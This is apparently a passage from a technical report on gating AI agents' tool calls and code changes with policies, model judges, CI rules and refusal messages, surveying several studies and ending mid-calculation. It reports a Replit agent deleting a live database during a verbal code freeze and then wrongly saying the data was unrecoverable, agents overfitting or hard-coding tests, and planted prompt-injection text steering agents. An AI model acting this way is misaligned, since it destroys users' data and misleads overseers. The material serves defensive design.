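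Reviewers examined 384 of the violations that ContextCov reported in the projects' existing code and agreed with 82.8% of them, so roughly one in six was wrong. The study didn't measure how many violations the checks missed. Some of the false reports occur because ContextCov deliberately reads unclear rules strictly. For example, it interprets "Use pnpm" as a ban on three other package managers everywhere in the project, even if the rule's author meant only one folder. Sharma argues that a false block prompts developers to write the rule more precisely. That seems reasonable if a developer is available, but an agent working overnight would be stuck.

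### A new policy for every task

NOMOS and ContextCov compile a policy once and apply it to every task. This is a problem for general assistants, because whether an action is right can depend on the request. Sending money is appropriate if the user asks for a refund, but not if they ask for a summary of their inbox.

Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, a system built mainly at Google, have a language model write a new policy for each request. The model sees only the request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes the policy before the agent reads any emails or websites, so planted text can't influence it. For "refund the person who sent me money last week", the policy might say:

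```
1. list the recent transactions
2. send money once, where the recipient and the amount
   match a payment received in the past week
```

The recipient comes from something the agent reads, but the policy specifies where the agent must find it. Such a policy could also let an agent open the link in Bob's message without letting it open every link in the chat.

Sometimes even the task is unknown at the start, as when a user says "Do the tasks on my TODO list." Sapien then allows the agent to fetch the list and generates the rest of the policy from its contents. Anyone who can edit the list can therefore influence the policy, but the user has already asked the agent to do whatever is on the list.

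Sapien had little effect on ordinary work. Across four models, agents completed one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than without a policy. To test security, Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent and checked whether the policy still left a way to achieve the attacker's goal. The policy ruled out 93% to 95% of the attacks on AgentDojo, but only 62% to 85% on longer tasks from the Toolathlon benchmark. These figures can't be compared directly with those for NOMOS, which come from attacks on a live agent.

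A policy used for only one task has no history to replay, and no person reviews it. Its mistakes are often trivial. One policy required the name "London Luxury Hotel" from the user's request, but the database called the hotel "London Luxury", so Sapien blocked the booking.

Sapien also wouldn't enforce the team's src/ rule unless the user mentioned it, because the policy generator doesn't read the project's rules file. A request to add an invoice export doesn't contain the rule about design notes, so the team would still need its own gate to enforce it.

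### Rules that need judgement

A team might also tell its agent to "make the smallest reasonable change". Code can count the changed lines, but that count can't define "reasonable". A limit of 50 lines would block a simple rename across 60 files and allow a pointless 40-line rewrite.

For such rules, a gate can use a model judge, a language model that decides whether the proposed action satisfies the rule. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) use one in *PolicyGuard* to check customer-service agents. They estimate that about two thirds of the requirements in the τ²-bench airline policy concern procedure, such as offering insurance or getting the customer's consent, and the evidence of whether the agent met these is usually in the conversation.

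Before each call that would change data, the judge in PolicyGuard reads the whole conversation, the proposed call, the policy and a checklist that a model prepared for that tool. It marks each checklist item as met or not met, then allows or blocks the call. If it blocks the call, it tells the agent what to do next, such as ask whether the customer wants insurance.

The table shows how many of the 50 airline tasks each agent solved in all four attempts. The code guards come from an earlier system, ToolGuard, and have access only to the contents of the proposed call.

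| Agent | No guard | Code guards | PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

*PolicyGuide* (2026) explains that some of these tasks ask for something the policy forbids, and others require the agent to make a correct change. With PolicyGuard, every agent correctly refused all 24 forbidden tasks in all four attempts at each. On the 26 tasks that required a change, two agents did no better than before and Sonnet 4.6 improved only slightly.

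When Kang and colleagues hid the conversation from a version of the judge that had no checklist, none of the 104 runs that required a change succeeded. Without the conversation, a judge can't check whether the customer agreed to a booking, so it has no basis for allowing one.

### How certain the judge must be

*Think Before You Act* describes a judge that outputs probabilities instead of written verdicts. A language model first turns the policy into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the customer confirmed the details of a cancellation. Before the agent changes any data, a small model called Kev takes the conversation, the policy and the proposed call as input, and outputs the probability that each answer is yes.

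The gate counts an answer as "no" only if the probability of "yes" is 5% or lower. If Kev's estimate of the chance that the customer confirmed is 3%, the gate can send the call back. At 20%, the gate treats the answer as "yes", even though "no" is more likely by Kev's estimate. A higher threshold would catch more violations but cause more false blocks. A 5% threshold doesn't guarantee a 5% error rate, because a model's probabilities can be wrong, and the only way to check them is to compare them with real cases.

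The researchers also removed questions that Kev answered with a confident "no" for more than 10% of a tool's calls during development, which eliminated 17 of the 86 airline questions. This probably prevented many false blocks, but they didn't check which calls were actually wrong, so they may have removed some questions that were catching real violations.

The gate can send a proposal back at most twice, however confident the judge is, and then it lets the next one through without checking it. This keeps a mistaken judge from trapping the agent, but it also lets an agent get its way by persisting. The gate therefore works as strong advice and can't enforce a rule that must never be broken.

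In this system, code compares dates, amounts and other facts from earlier tool results, while Kev handles questions about the conversation. In a single run through the airline tasks with GPT-4.1 as the agent, the success rate was 50% without checks, 57% with only Kev, 68% with only code and 72% with both. The difference between 68% and 72% is only two tasks, which is too few to conclude from this run that adding Kev to the code checks helped.

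This seems to contradict PolicyGuard's results, where the judge did better than code. The results probably differ because ToolGuard's checks had access only to the proposed call, while those in *Think Before You Act* could also read earlier tool results. Before replacing a disappointing code check with a judge, a team should find out whether the code had access to the relevant records.

A refusal may also help simply by making the agent reconsider. To test this, the researchers sent back every proposed change once, whether or not anything was wrong with it. This didn't help GPT-4.1, but it raised the share of tasks gpt-oss-120b solved in all three runs from 32% to 42%, as much as the full system did.

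### Errors and delay

Yu and colleagues compared a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, with their hand-written scoring rules on about 160 recorded changes. The two disagreed on 77. The judge was wrong about recorded facts in 30 of these cases, and the rules were wrong in three. Nearly all the other disagreements depended on how one interprets the policy. Among its errors, the judge classified bookings made 23 hours earlier as too old for a 24-hour cancellation window, a check that a line of code would have got right every time.

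Judges can also interpret words too literally. One of Sapien's judges blocked a change to a user's "standing order" for rent because the bank had stored it as a single payment. In *Think Before You Act*, a check meant to catch agents giving up too early flagged 26% of hand-offs to a human in airline conversations that had otherwise gone well, so the researchers switched it off for that domain.

Planted text may also mislead a judge. Sapien limits the damage by showing the judge only what it needs, such as a document and the email that should summarise it. If the judge wrongly approves the email, the rest of the policy still determines who can receive it.

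A judge also slows the agent down. With Yu and colleagues' own version of PolicyGuard, the average conversation took 37.1 seconds, 74% longer than the 21.3 seconds with the NOMOS gate. The judge made 347 model calls in 250 conversations, while the gate made none. The difference in completed tasks was too small to be meaningful. The researchers were testing a competitor to their own system, so an independent measurement would be useful, but some delay is unavoidable when every change has to wait for another model. When they used a smaller local model as the judge, the share of tasks solved in all five runs was 16%, half the share with the gate.

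### Choosing a form for each rule

The choice depends mostly on whether a record exists that settles the question, and on how much harm a wrong answer would do.

| Rule | Suitable form | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Never run `npm publish` | Code | The command itself shows the violation |
| Cancel only within 24 hours of booking | Code | The booking record contains the time, and judges make mistakes with dates |
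| Offer insurance before booking | Judge that can block | The evidence is in the conversation, and the agent can easily correct the omission |
| Don't use another component's stored settings | Judge that warns | Someone has to decide which component owns a setting, as in ContextCov, which only warns about such rules |
| Make the smallest reasonable change | Instruction, perhaps with a judge's comments | Reasonable people disagree, so a refusal would often be arbitrary |

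None of these studies tested a judge on a rule as vague as the last one. A team that wants to try this could start by having the judge comment on finished changes and comparing its comments with those of human reviewers.

A team can move some rules from a judge to code by changing its process. The approval record does this for the design note. Without it, a judge would have to guess from a chat whether someone had approved the note. An airline could do the same with a confirmation button that shows the customer the booking details. The button takes some work to build, but the gate can then check whether the customer clicked it, so a model doesn't have to interpret "sounds good, go ahead".

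## What the pipeline analogy explains and where it fails

Continuous integration relies on records that software can check. A test run ends in a pass or a fail, and a review ends in an approval from a named account, so the service that hosts the code can accept or reject a change without interpreting anyone's words. Much of this carries over to agents, but programmers designed continuous integration for people who submit finished changes a few at a time, and agents often don't work that way.

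### From branch to deployment

Suppose the design note for the invoice export has been approved and the agent starts writing the code. It works on a branch, a separate line of development that doesn't affect the shared code. When it finishes, it opens a pull request, a request to merge its branch into the main branch, which is the version the team ships. The team can block the change at several stages.

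| Stage | What the team can block |
|---|---|
| Commits on the agent's branch | Usually nothing, though a rule can refuse commits without a verified signature |
| Changes to the main branch | Any change that doesn't arrive in a pull request |
| Required status checks | A merge before all required checks have passed |
| Review | A merge without the required approvals |
| Trial deployment | A merge before the change has deployed successfully to staging |
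| Release | Deployment of a version without passing tests or a person's approval |

On GitHub, every row except the last can be a rule in a ruleset, a group of rules for particular branches. GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets* covers the signatures and trial deployments. The required checks are usually the CI server's tests, and according to GitHub's *About branch protection rules*, nobody can merge until they all pass. A team can also assign a file an owner, who must approve any pull request that changes it.

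GitHub's merge queue, which tests several pull requests together before merging them, treats a required check as failed if it doesn't report within a time limit set by the team. This gate is therefore fail-closed, while a Claude Code hook that times out fails open by default. A wrong refusal also does less harm here, because the change waits on its branch.

The CI server can hold the only credential that can deploy the release. The team can also make the server wait until a named person approves the version.

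Each ruleset has a bypass list of people and programs it doesn't apply to. GitHub (2023) gives an example with two rulesets. The first has no exceptions, requires pull requests, and stops anyone from deleting the main branch or overwriting its history. The second requires status checks but exempts one bot, so the bot can skip the checks but still can't delete the branch. If a team puts its agent on a bypass list for required checks, those checks are only advice for that agent.

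A rule can also exist without blocking anything. The US Department of Veterans Affairs' *Required status checks* gives instructions for creating a ruleset for CodeQL, a tool that searches code for security flaws. Under these instructions, the ruleset, called "Required CodeQL Scans", has the status "Evaluate", a trial mode that doesn't block merges, and the repository's administrators are on the bypass list. A trial is a sensible way to find false blocks, but someone has to remember to turn on blocking afterwards.

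### What carries over to agents

The checks run on a server that the author of the change doesn't control. The agent may report that the tests pass, but GitHub uses the server's result. According to a settings reference hosted by Mintlify, a ruleset identifies a required check by its name and, optionally, by the app that reports it. A team that uses an agent should probably specify the app, so that a result with the right name from another program doesn't count.

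Each result also applies only to one version. A commit has an identifier computed from its contents, like the hash of the design note, so a pass for one commit doesn't cover the next. Approvals need the same protection, and the setting `dismiss_stale_reviews_on_push` provides it by making an approval lapse when someone adds commits to the pull request. Another setting requires the tests to run on the change combined with the latest shared code, because two changes can fail together even if each passes alone.

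Finally, the service keeps a record of the results. If customers report wrong invoices next month, the team can find out which version introduced the error, which tests ran on it and who approved it. A hook on a developer's computer leaves no such record unless its author adds one, which usually takes a few lines of code.

### A code freeze stated in words

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app on Replit, a platform where users create software by talking to an agent. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted the app's live database during a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change a system. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

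The freeze existed only in the conversation. SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding* describes eleven warnings in capital letters and adds that Replit had no way to enforce a freeze. The app also used one database for both testing and live data, which SaaStr hadn't realised. The agent had the same access during the freeze as before it, so the destructive command worked.

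Afterwards, the agent told Lemkin he couldn't restore the data, but he tried anyway and succeeded. The agent also said it had panicked, but this is no better evidence of the cause than the PocketOS agent's "confession".

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. In Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, he says the company had begun separating development and production databases automatically "to prevent this categorically". According to Replit's *Development and production databases*, the agent can now change the development database but can only read a copy of the production one. If it removes a column in development, the removal reaches production only when the user publishes the app. Replit flags changes that could delete data and applies them only after the user approves.

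This restriction is a much better safeguard than another warning, but a user can still approve a harmful change. For example, Replit drops the data in a renamed column if the user doesn't confirm that the column has only been renamed. The restriction also covers only the database that Replit manages. If the app uses an outside database, the agent's access probably depends on the credential stored in the app.

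Separate databases don't enforce a freeze either, because the agent can still change the code. Replit also promised a mode in which users can plan with the agent without changing anything, but SaaStr doubted that this would enforce a freeze. To enforce one, the platform would have to revoke the agent's write access to the code and the databases until the freeze ends.

### Actions that never enter the pipeline

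Replit's agent and the one at PocketOS each deleted a database without needing a pull request. A database command, a payment or an email takes effect when the receiving server accepts it, so it can't wait on a branch for tests and a review.

A team can move some of these actions into the pipeline. The agent can write a database change as a file in the repository, and the CI server can apply it after the tests and a review. An agent that writes to customers can save its emails as drafts for someone to send. Both arrangements work only if the agent has no credential that lets it change the production database or send email itself.

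A team can prepare to undo actions that have to stay outside. Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* describes automatic snapshots of the code, the conversation and connected databases. The team can use a snapshot to restore a deleted table, but not to recall a sent email.

### Finished changes and unfinished work

A pull request normally contains work that its author considers ready, but a tool-call gate interrupts work in progress, when failing tests are normal. Programmers often write a failing test first and then the code that makes it pass. If the team's gate allowed edits only while all tests passed, the agent could never repair a failure, because the repair requires an edit. The test rule should therefore apply at the merge or the deployment.

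Blocking an agent partway through a task can also leave things worse than either finishing or not starting. Suppose the agent is renaming a function across six files, and a hook blocks the fourth edit because that file is protected. Three files now use the new name and three use the old one, so the program no longer runs. When a required check fails in a pipeline, by contrast, the shared code stays as it was.

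The team can reduce this problem by having the agent list the files it expects to change, then checking that list before work starts. The team can also judge a group of edits together, as Tether does with all the effects of a shell command. Neither option replaces the early gate on src/.

### When the agent also writes the tests

Human programmers often write the tests for their own code, and they can usually propose changes to the pipeline's configuration, which is often a file in the same repository. An agent can do all of this in one task, and may have good reasons to. For example, the invoice export needs new tests, and a new software library may require a configuration change.

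One misunderstanding can affect everything the agent writes. If the agent believes that exported totals should leave out tax, it will write code that leaves out tax and a test that expects this. The required check then passes even though the invoices are wrong. In Dhuri's experiment, Codex CLI also relied on its own tests when it mistakenly reported that work was complete. An agent may also delete a correct old test because it conflicts with the new code.

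| Remedy | How it helps | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Protected test files | The agent can add tests but can't change or delete existing ones | Legitimate corrections to tests have to wait for a person |
| Hidden tests | The agent can't fit its code to tests it hasn't seen | Someone else has to write them, and the agent can't use them for debugging |
| A separate reviewer | Someone who didn't write the change may notice the wrong assumption | It takes a person's time, and a second model may share the first one's mistake |
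| Owner approval for pipeline files | The agent can't weaken a check without a person agreeing | Routine configuration changes also have to wait |

GitHub's rule on file owners can cover the last row, and it also works for existing tests. The list of owners needs an owner too. Otherwise, the agent could propose removing the protection in the same pull request.

### Thirty attempts at the same check

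A person whose change fails might try again two or three times. An agent can try thirty times in an afternoon. Suppose it can't solve the problem, so every attempt is wrong, but each attempt has a 2% chance of passing anyway. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of them passes is:

```
1 − 0.98^30 ≈ 45%
```

With a limit of five attempts, it would be about 10%.

Real attempts aren't independent. The same wrong code usually fails the same test every time, which lowers the risk. But the agent also reads each failure message and adjusts its code, which may lead it to the right answer or to code that satisfies only those tests. Researchers in automatic program repair call the latter an overfitted patch.

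The team will usually want to know how likely a passing change is to be wrong. This depends on how often the agent gets the task right. The table is based on the assumptions that correct changes always pass, that wrong ones pass 2% of the time, and that the agent stops as soon as a change passes.

| Chance that any one attempt is correct | Chance that the change that passes is wrong |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2% |
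| 5% | 28% |
| 1% | 66% |

Passing the same tests is good evidence on an easy task but poor evidence on a very hard one. The team won't know the values in the first column, but many failures in a row suggest that the task is hard for the agent. The pipeline should therefore show reviewers how many attempts failed before the pass.

Hidden tests help here if they run only once, on the version that passes the visible tests. If they also let 2% of wrong changes through, and their errors are unrelated to those of the visible tests, the 45% falls to about 0.9%. This protection disappears if the agent sees the result and keeps trying, because the hidden tests then become another check the agent can retry.

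### Changes that pass but that maintainers reject

METR, an organisation that measures the capabilities of AI systems, has tested whether patches that pass automated tests would also be merged into the project. Its study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives an issue and the code as it was before the repair. Its patch counts as working if it passes tests that the agent can't see.

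Four maintainers from three of these projects reviewed 296 patches by five models and decided whether they would merge each one. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written a patch. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years earlier, and would have merged only 68% of them. METR divided merge rates by this figure, so a raw rate of 34% becomes 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the agents' patches that passed the tests. Some rejected patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, which tests rarely measure. Others broke unrelated code or didn't solve the issue, faults that tests are supposed to catch.

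The result doesn't give a rejection rate for today's agents, because the newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic has since replaced. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a developer would normally revise a patch after a review, and METR doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of passing. The maintainers also worked without their usual automated checks. However, METR made passing easier in one respect by asking the maintainers to ignore missing tests.

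The issues were also small, with human repairs averaging about 17 lines. In an earlier study of 18 tasks, where METR's own staff reviewed the code, the average was over 500 lines. Reviewers probably find more to object to in a change of that size.

The 68% baseline means that nearly a third of the patches the projects had once accepted failed a second review. The reviewers may have lacked context or applied newer standards, but human approval gates clearly don't always produce the same decision on the same request.

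### Correct changes that fail

A check can also fail because the test is faulty. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes OpenAI's audit of 138 problems from the benchmark, chosen because its o3 model hadn't solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or the problem description for 59.4% of the problems.

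In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow and accepted only one way of writing the solution. For example, one set of tests imports a function, `get_annotation`, that the issue never mentions. A patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails before the tests run. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for behaviour that the description didn't specify. One problem describes a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests cover three.

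The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which were ones that a model often failed. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. Epoch AI, a research organisation, had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the benchmark's problems were flawed.

In METR's study, maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the tests for 27 issues and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one issue. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's result, but METR counted good patches that the tests had actually rejected, while OpenAI counted tests that would reject a good patch if someone wrote one. A faulty test doesn't affect METR's count if the patch is wrong anyway. METR's sample was also very small and covered only three projects.

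The audit also weakens the evidence from passes. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one case, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning shows it knew the name from the software's later release notes. A team with private code has less reason to worry that the model has already seen the answer.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* describes a similar audit of that benchmark.

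In a team's own pipeline, an overly narrow test can block correct code. Because the agent can easily retry, it may keep rewriting the code until it matches the test's hidden assumption, or it may edit the test. If the team has protected the test files, the agent needs a way to report that a test looks wrong and have a person decide, because the protection also prevents the agent from correcting faulty tests.

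### Human review as a gate with limited capacity

Most of these remedies need a person to review something, and agents can produce changes faster than people can read them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI.

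The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The share of pull requests without any human review rose from 11% to 32%. If the 11% figure comes from the same months as the baseline for total pull requests, the number without human review grew about ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled.

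A merge rule that requires one approval can't distinguish a careful review from a quick click. When approvals per reviewer double and comments don't increase, reviewers are probably reading less closely. A single approval without a comment doesn't prove that the reviewer was careless, since some changes need no comment.

The company's delays also became shorter mainly because fewer changes went through careful review. The 90th-percentile time from first commit to merge for its pull requests peaked at about 66 hours in 2025 and later fell. For pull requests that had a human review with comments, it peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 hours in 2026, above its earlier level of 63.

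He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This may mean much of the earlier review was unnecessary. But these measures miss service failures, unnoticed defects and code that will be hard to maintain. The study also covers only one company, which was unusually keen on AI and didn't limit what its developers spent on it.

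He et al. recommend deciding in advance which changes may skip human review. For the example team, the design note is worth reviewing because reading a page before the work starts takes less effort than rejecting a large change afterwards. Changes to existing tests, the pipeline's configuration and the structure of the production database should also need an owner's approval. If the team required approval for every corrected typo, reviewers would probably start approving changes without reading them, including the important ones.

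## Blocking compared with advising

Most studies that compare gates with advisory checks also change something else, such as how much information the agent receives. EviACT, a research system in which an agent repairs bugs, allows a fairer comparison because its developers ran the same checks both as gates and as advice.

### Three checks that block or advise

Meng and colleagues tested EviACT on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real bugs in open-source Python projects. For each task, a language model reads the bug report and writes tests that should fail as long as the bug exists. EviACT runs them on the faulty code, keeps a log of the failures, and applies three checks:

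1. Before the agent writes a patch, EviACT uses the log to pick out the three most suspicious passages of code. The agent has to keep its edits to those passages.
2. Before any test runs on a patch, the patch must be well formed, apply to the existing code and compile. If it fails, the agent gets the error messages and tries again.
3. Before the project's full test suite runs, the tests written from the bug report must pass. If they keep failing, EviACT sends the agent back to look for the bug elsewhere.

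In the advisory version, EviACT ran every check and added the results to the agent's prompt, but a failed check didn't stop the next stage. Both versions used the same model (DeepSeek-V4-Pro), prompts, and per-task limits (45 minutes and 56 tool calls).

Averaged over three runs, the agent solved 68.3% of the tasks with no checks, 72.7% when the checks advised, and 81.0% when they blocked. Showing the agent the check results accounts for about a third of the total gain, and blocking accounts for the rest. The 95% confidence interval for the gain from blocking is 5.7 to 11.1 percentage points.

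Blocking also lowered the average cost of a task from 3.4 cents to about 1 cent. An example from a Java project suggests why. Without checks, the agent searched for the word "Exception", opened the wrong file and made 19 failed attempts to patch it before its budget ran out. With the checks, the agent used the failure log to find the right part of the program and needed only one patch.

Blocking didn't help on every task. The agent solved 42 tasks only with blocking and 11 only with advice, counting a task as solved if at least two of the three runs succeeded. The paper doesn't explain those 11, and some are probably due to chance. In others, a check may have blocked correct work. The right file was missing from EviACT's first three suggestions in about 5% of tasks, and an agent that only receives advice can ignore a bad suggestion immediately. A test that a model wrote from a bug report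 can also be wrong and reject a correct patch.

### What one system and one model can show

The experiment shows that blocking can improve results when the information stays the same, but not how large the effect would be for another agent. SWE-bench Lite contains only bugs that developers fixed within a single file, which suits a limit of three passages. The researchers also designed EviACT around blocking and didn't adapt the prompts for an agent that could ignore the checks.

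EviACT also does more than refuse calls. In about 15% of tasks, it sent the agent back to look for the bug again after repeated test failures. The agent then solved about a quarter of those tasks, adding roughly 3.6 percentage points to the overall result. A hook that only refuses calls might not produce this part of the gain.

All three checks also helped the agent do its own task, since a patch that doesn't compile can't repair anything. The example team's src/ rule makes the agent wait for a person, so it may delay the task without making success more likely. The EviACT result is much more relevant to the team's deployment rule, which requires passing tests, than to the src/ rule.

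*Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) covers more models but is harder to interpret. It tested six models on 580 scenarios about email, calendars, customer service and similar work, and compared safety instructions in the system prompt with checks that ran before each tool call. The instructions changed the scores of Gemini-3-Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Pro by less than half a point but raised DeepSeek-V3.2's score by 5.5 points. The checks raised every model's score, by 2.8 to 7.7 points.

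With Claude Opus 4.5, the checks turned 30 of 151 failures into successes and wrongly blocked 2 of 429 scenarios that had succeeded without them. However, a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, carried out the checks. It read the whole conversation and told the agent what was wrong as well as blocking it, and the researchers didn't test this advice without the blocking. Sonnet 4.5 also generated the scenarios and scored the results, and most of the researchers work for Vectara, which sells a platform for agents.

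### Patches that pass every check and are still wrong

Meng and colleagues also examined 100 patches that passed all the tests, 25 from each of four benchmarks. Two of the researchers judged each patch independently and then settled their disagreements. They found that 78 patches were correct and 12 overfitted the tests, and they couldn't decide on the other 10.

The overfitted patches hard-coded the behaviour the tests expected, weakened the program's logic, or repaired only the case the tests covered. EviACT's prompt forbids hard-coding behaviour for the failing test, so some of these patches also broke a written instruction that no gate enforced.

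The audit can't show whether blocking makes overfitting more common, because the researchers didn't examine patches from the advisory version. Those patches had to pass the same final tests to count as solutions, so they probably include some overfitted ones too.

### What agents do after a refusal

When a call is refused, an agent may correct it, do the missing step, ask someone, repeat it or give up. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) measured some of these reactions and tested whether an explanation improves them.

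The LeanGuard gate checks tool calls against rules written in Lean, a programming language that also supports mathematical proofs about programs. Its developers proved that the gate decides every call exactly as its formal rules require. The proof doesn't show that the rules match the written policy. A language model helped translate the policy into rules, and people then corrected the translation.

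Five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, attempted 278 customer-service tasks from τ²-bench under three conditions. The first had no gate. In the second, a gate blocked any call that broke a rule and reported only that the call hadn't run. In the third, the gate's message also named the broken rule and gave a hint, such as "ask the customer to confirm the exchange".

| Model | Tasks completed, no gate | Bare refusals | Explained refusals |
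|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 48.9% | 41.4% | 45.3% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 68.3% | 66.9% | 72.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 83.8% | 79.5% | 82.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 84.9% | 80.9% | 83.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 77.7% | 75.9% | 71.2% |
| All models | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |

Without the gate, the agents made at least 33 changes that the rules forbid. With it, they made none.

The gate significantly lowered the share of completed tasks when refusals came without an explanation (p = 0.007). When refusals included an explanation, the drop was not significant (p = 0.21). The difference between the two kinds of refusal was also not significant (p = 0.13), so the evidence that explanations help agents complete tasks is at most suggestive.

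The largest model did worse when refusals came with explanations, but the explanations are probably not the reason. It solved 43 tasks with bare refusals that it failed with explanations. 35 of those failures involved no refusal, so the model never saw an explanation. Each task ran once per condition with a simulated customer whose answers varied, so chance could account for much of the difference.

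The agents' next steps give better evidence that explanations help. Agents repeated the same call and were refused again 30% of the time after a bare refusal and 22% of the time after an explained one. They met the missing requirement and then completed the action in 34 of 620 cases (5.5%) after bare refusals and 48 of 526 (9.1%) after explained ones (p = 0.02).

Many of the refused actions were never supposed to happen, which helps explain why even 9.1% looks low. Sankar and colleagues sorted 1,613 refusals by what would have fixed the problem.

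| What the agent should have done | Refusals |
|---|---|
| Used a tool of its own, usually instead of one on the customer's device | 534 |
| Done an earlier step, such as identifying the customer | 298 |
| Changed the details of the call | 252 |
| Asked for the customer's approval | 185 |
| Moved on, because the action was already complete | 191 |
| Moved on, because the policy forbids the action | 153 |

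In about a fifth of these cases, no correction could have made the call acceptable. An agent that keeps looking for one wastes time and may find a route that the gate doesn't cover.

### Writing a useful refusal

Suppose the agent asks to create src/export.py while the design note is still waiting for review. This message is nearly useless:

```
Permission denied.
```

It looks like a technical fault with the folder, and a capable agent may respond by looking for another way to write the file. This one is much better:

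```
Blocked: creating src/export.py
Rule: new files under src/ need an approved design note.
Status: docs/export-design.md is waiting for review.
Next step: ask the user to arrange a review, then try again.
Do not create this file by another route.
Meanwhile, you can still edit existing files.
```

The agent can now tell that the refusal is deliberate, which requirement is unmet and who can meet it. The last line gives it something to do other than repeat the request.

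The status and the next step should depend on the result of the gate's check. If there is no note, the agent should write one. If the agent edited the note after someone approved it, it should ask for another review. The gate has to distinguish these cases anyway, so a separate message for each takes little extra work. If nobody can permit the action, the message should include that fact so the agent can report the problem and stop trying.

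The model judge in Claude Code's Auto Mode also returns a reason with each refusal. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the judge adds an instruction to find a safer approach and not to work around the block. This instruction is only advice, like the fifth line of the team's message. It may stop an agent from trying other routes, but the team still has to cover them.

A refusal could also include a suggested call that the rules allow. LeanGuard searches for one by changing the details of the refused call while keeping to the user's intent. It found a permitted version for 88 of the 252 refusals that only needed different details, typically in about 2 milliseconds each. Most of these versions sent a refund to the customer's original payment method. The researchers ran this search after the experiment, so they don't know whether the suggestions would have helped agents.

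Suggesting the nearest permitted call wouldn't help much with the src/ rule. That call would put the same file in a different folder, which satisfies the gate but still skips the design review. Suggested corrections are much more useful when a call's details are wrong than when the agent has skipped a step.

### What blocking costs

A false block can prevent a correct change altogether, as the airline agent's baggage gate did, or stop the agent early in a task so that later steps also fail. Sankar and colleagues tested an extreme case on a second benchmark, DTap, where they let agents read data but not change anything. The success rate of direct prompt-injection attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but agents completed only 12.5% of ordinary tasks, down from 53.1%.

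The gate had almost no effect on ordinary telecom tasks, which rarely require changes. Elsewhere, one missing permission could make a whole task fail. Agents solved 1,918 ordinary tasks without the gate but not with it. In 992 of those, the gate first refused to let the agent register a patient in a medical application, and later requests about that patient usually failed too.

Rules also need upkeep. The researchers wrote 45 rules for 43 tools in τ²-bench and had to describe 199 tools in detail for DTap. In the DTap tests, LeanGuard refused 5,792 calls because it couldn't determine what they would do, and nearly half of these were general shell commands. On τ²-bench, faults in the software connecting the gate to the benchmark caused 72 of the 1,702 blocked calls. A policy can also be stricter than intended. LeanGuard allowed only one modification per retail order, which is stricter than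 the benchmark's policy and may partly explain why agents completed fewer retail tasks with the gate.

The delay after a block depends on who has to act. If the agent can correct the problem, a refusal may add only one more call to the model. If a person has to approve something, the agent may wait for hours. An unattended agent that requests a design review at midnight probably won't get one until morning. The team can limit the lost time by giving the agent other tasks to work on, or by making it save its work and report exactly what it is waiting for.

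Auto Mode ends an unattended run after three refusals in a row or 20 in total. This stops an agent that keeps attempting something dangerous, but mistaken refusals also count towards the limit. If a gate wrongly refused 2% of legitimate calls, an agent that did nothing wrong would reach 20 refusals after about 1,000 calls on average. At 0.4%, it would take about 5,000 calls.

Blocking an action can cause serious harm in settings where delay is dangerous. In 2010, Strom and colleagues published a randomized trial of a near-absolute block on prescribing two drugs that can interact dangerously. Clinicians who received the block abandoned the combination much more often than those who received the usual warning, but the researchers ended the trial early because the block had delayed treatment that some patients needed. The participants were people, so we can't use the trial to predict how an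 AI agent would react, but it shows why compliance alone is a poor measure of whether a gate works.

### When a gate is worth its cost

A rough calculation can help a team decide whether to add a gate to a rule that agents already receive as advice. The numbers here are an illustration, not measurements. Suppose that, without advice, 0.5% of calls would break the rule, and that advice prevents 80% of those violations. A gate would stop all the remaining violations but would also refuse 2% of legitimate calls. In 10,000 calls:

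```
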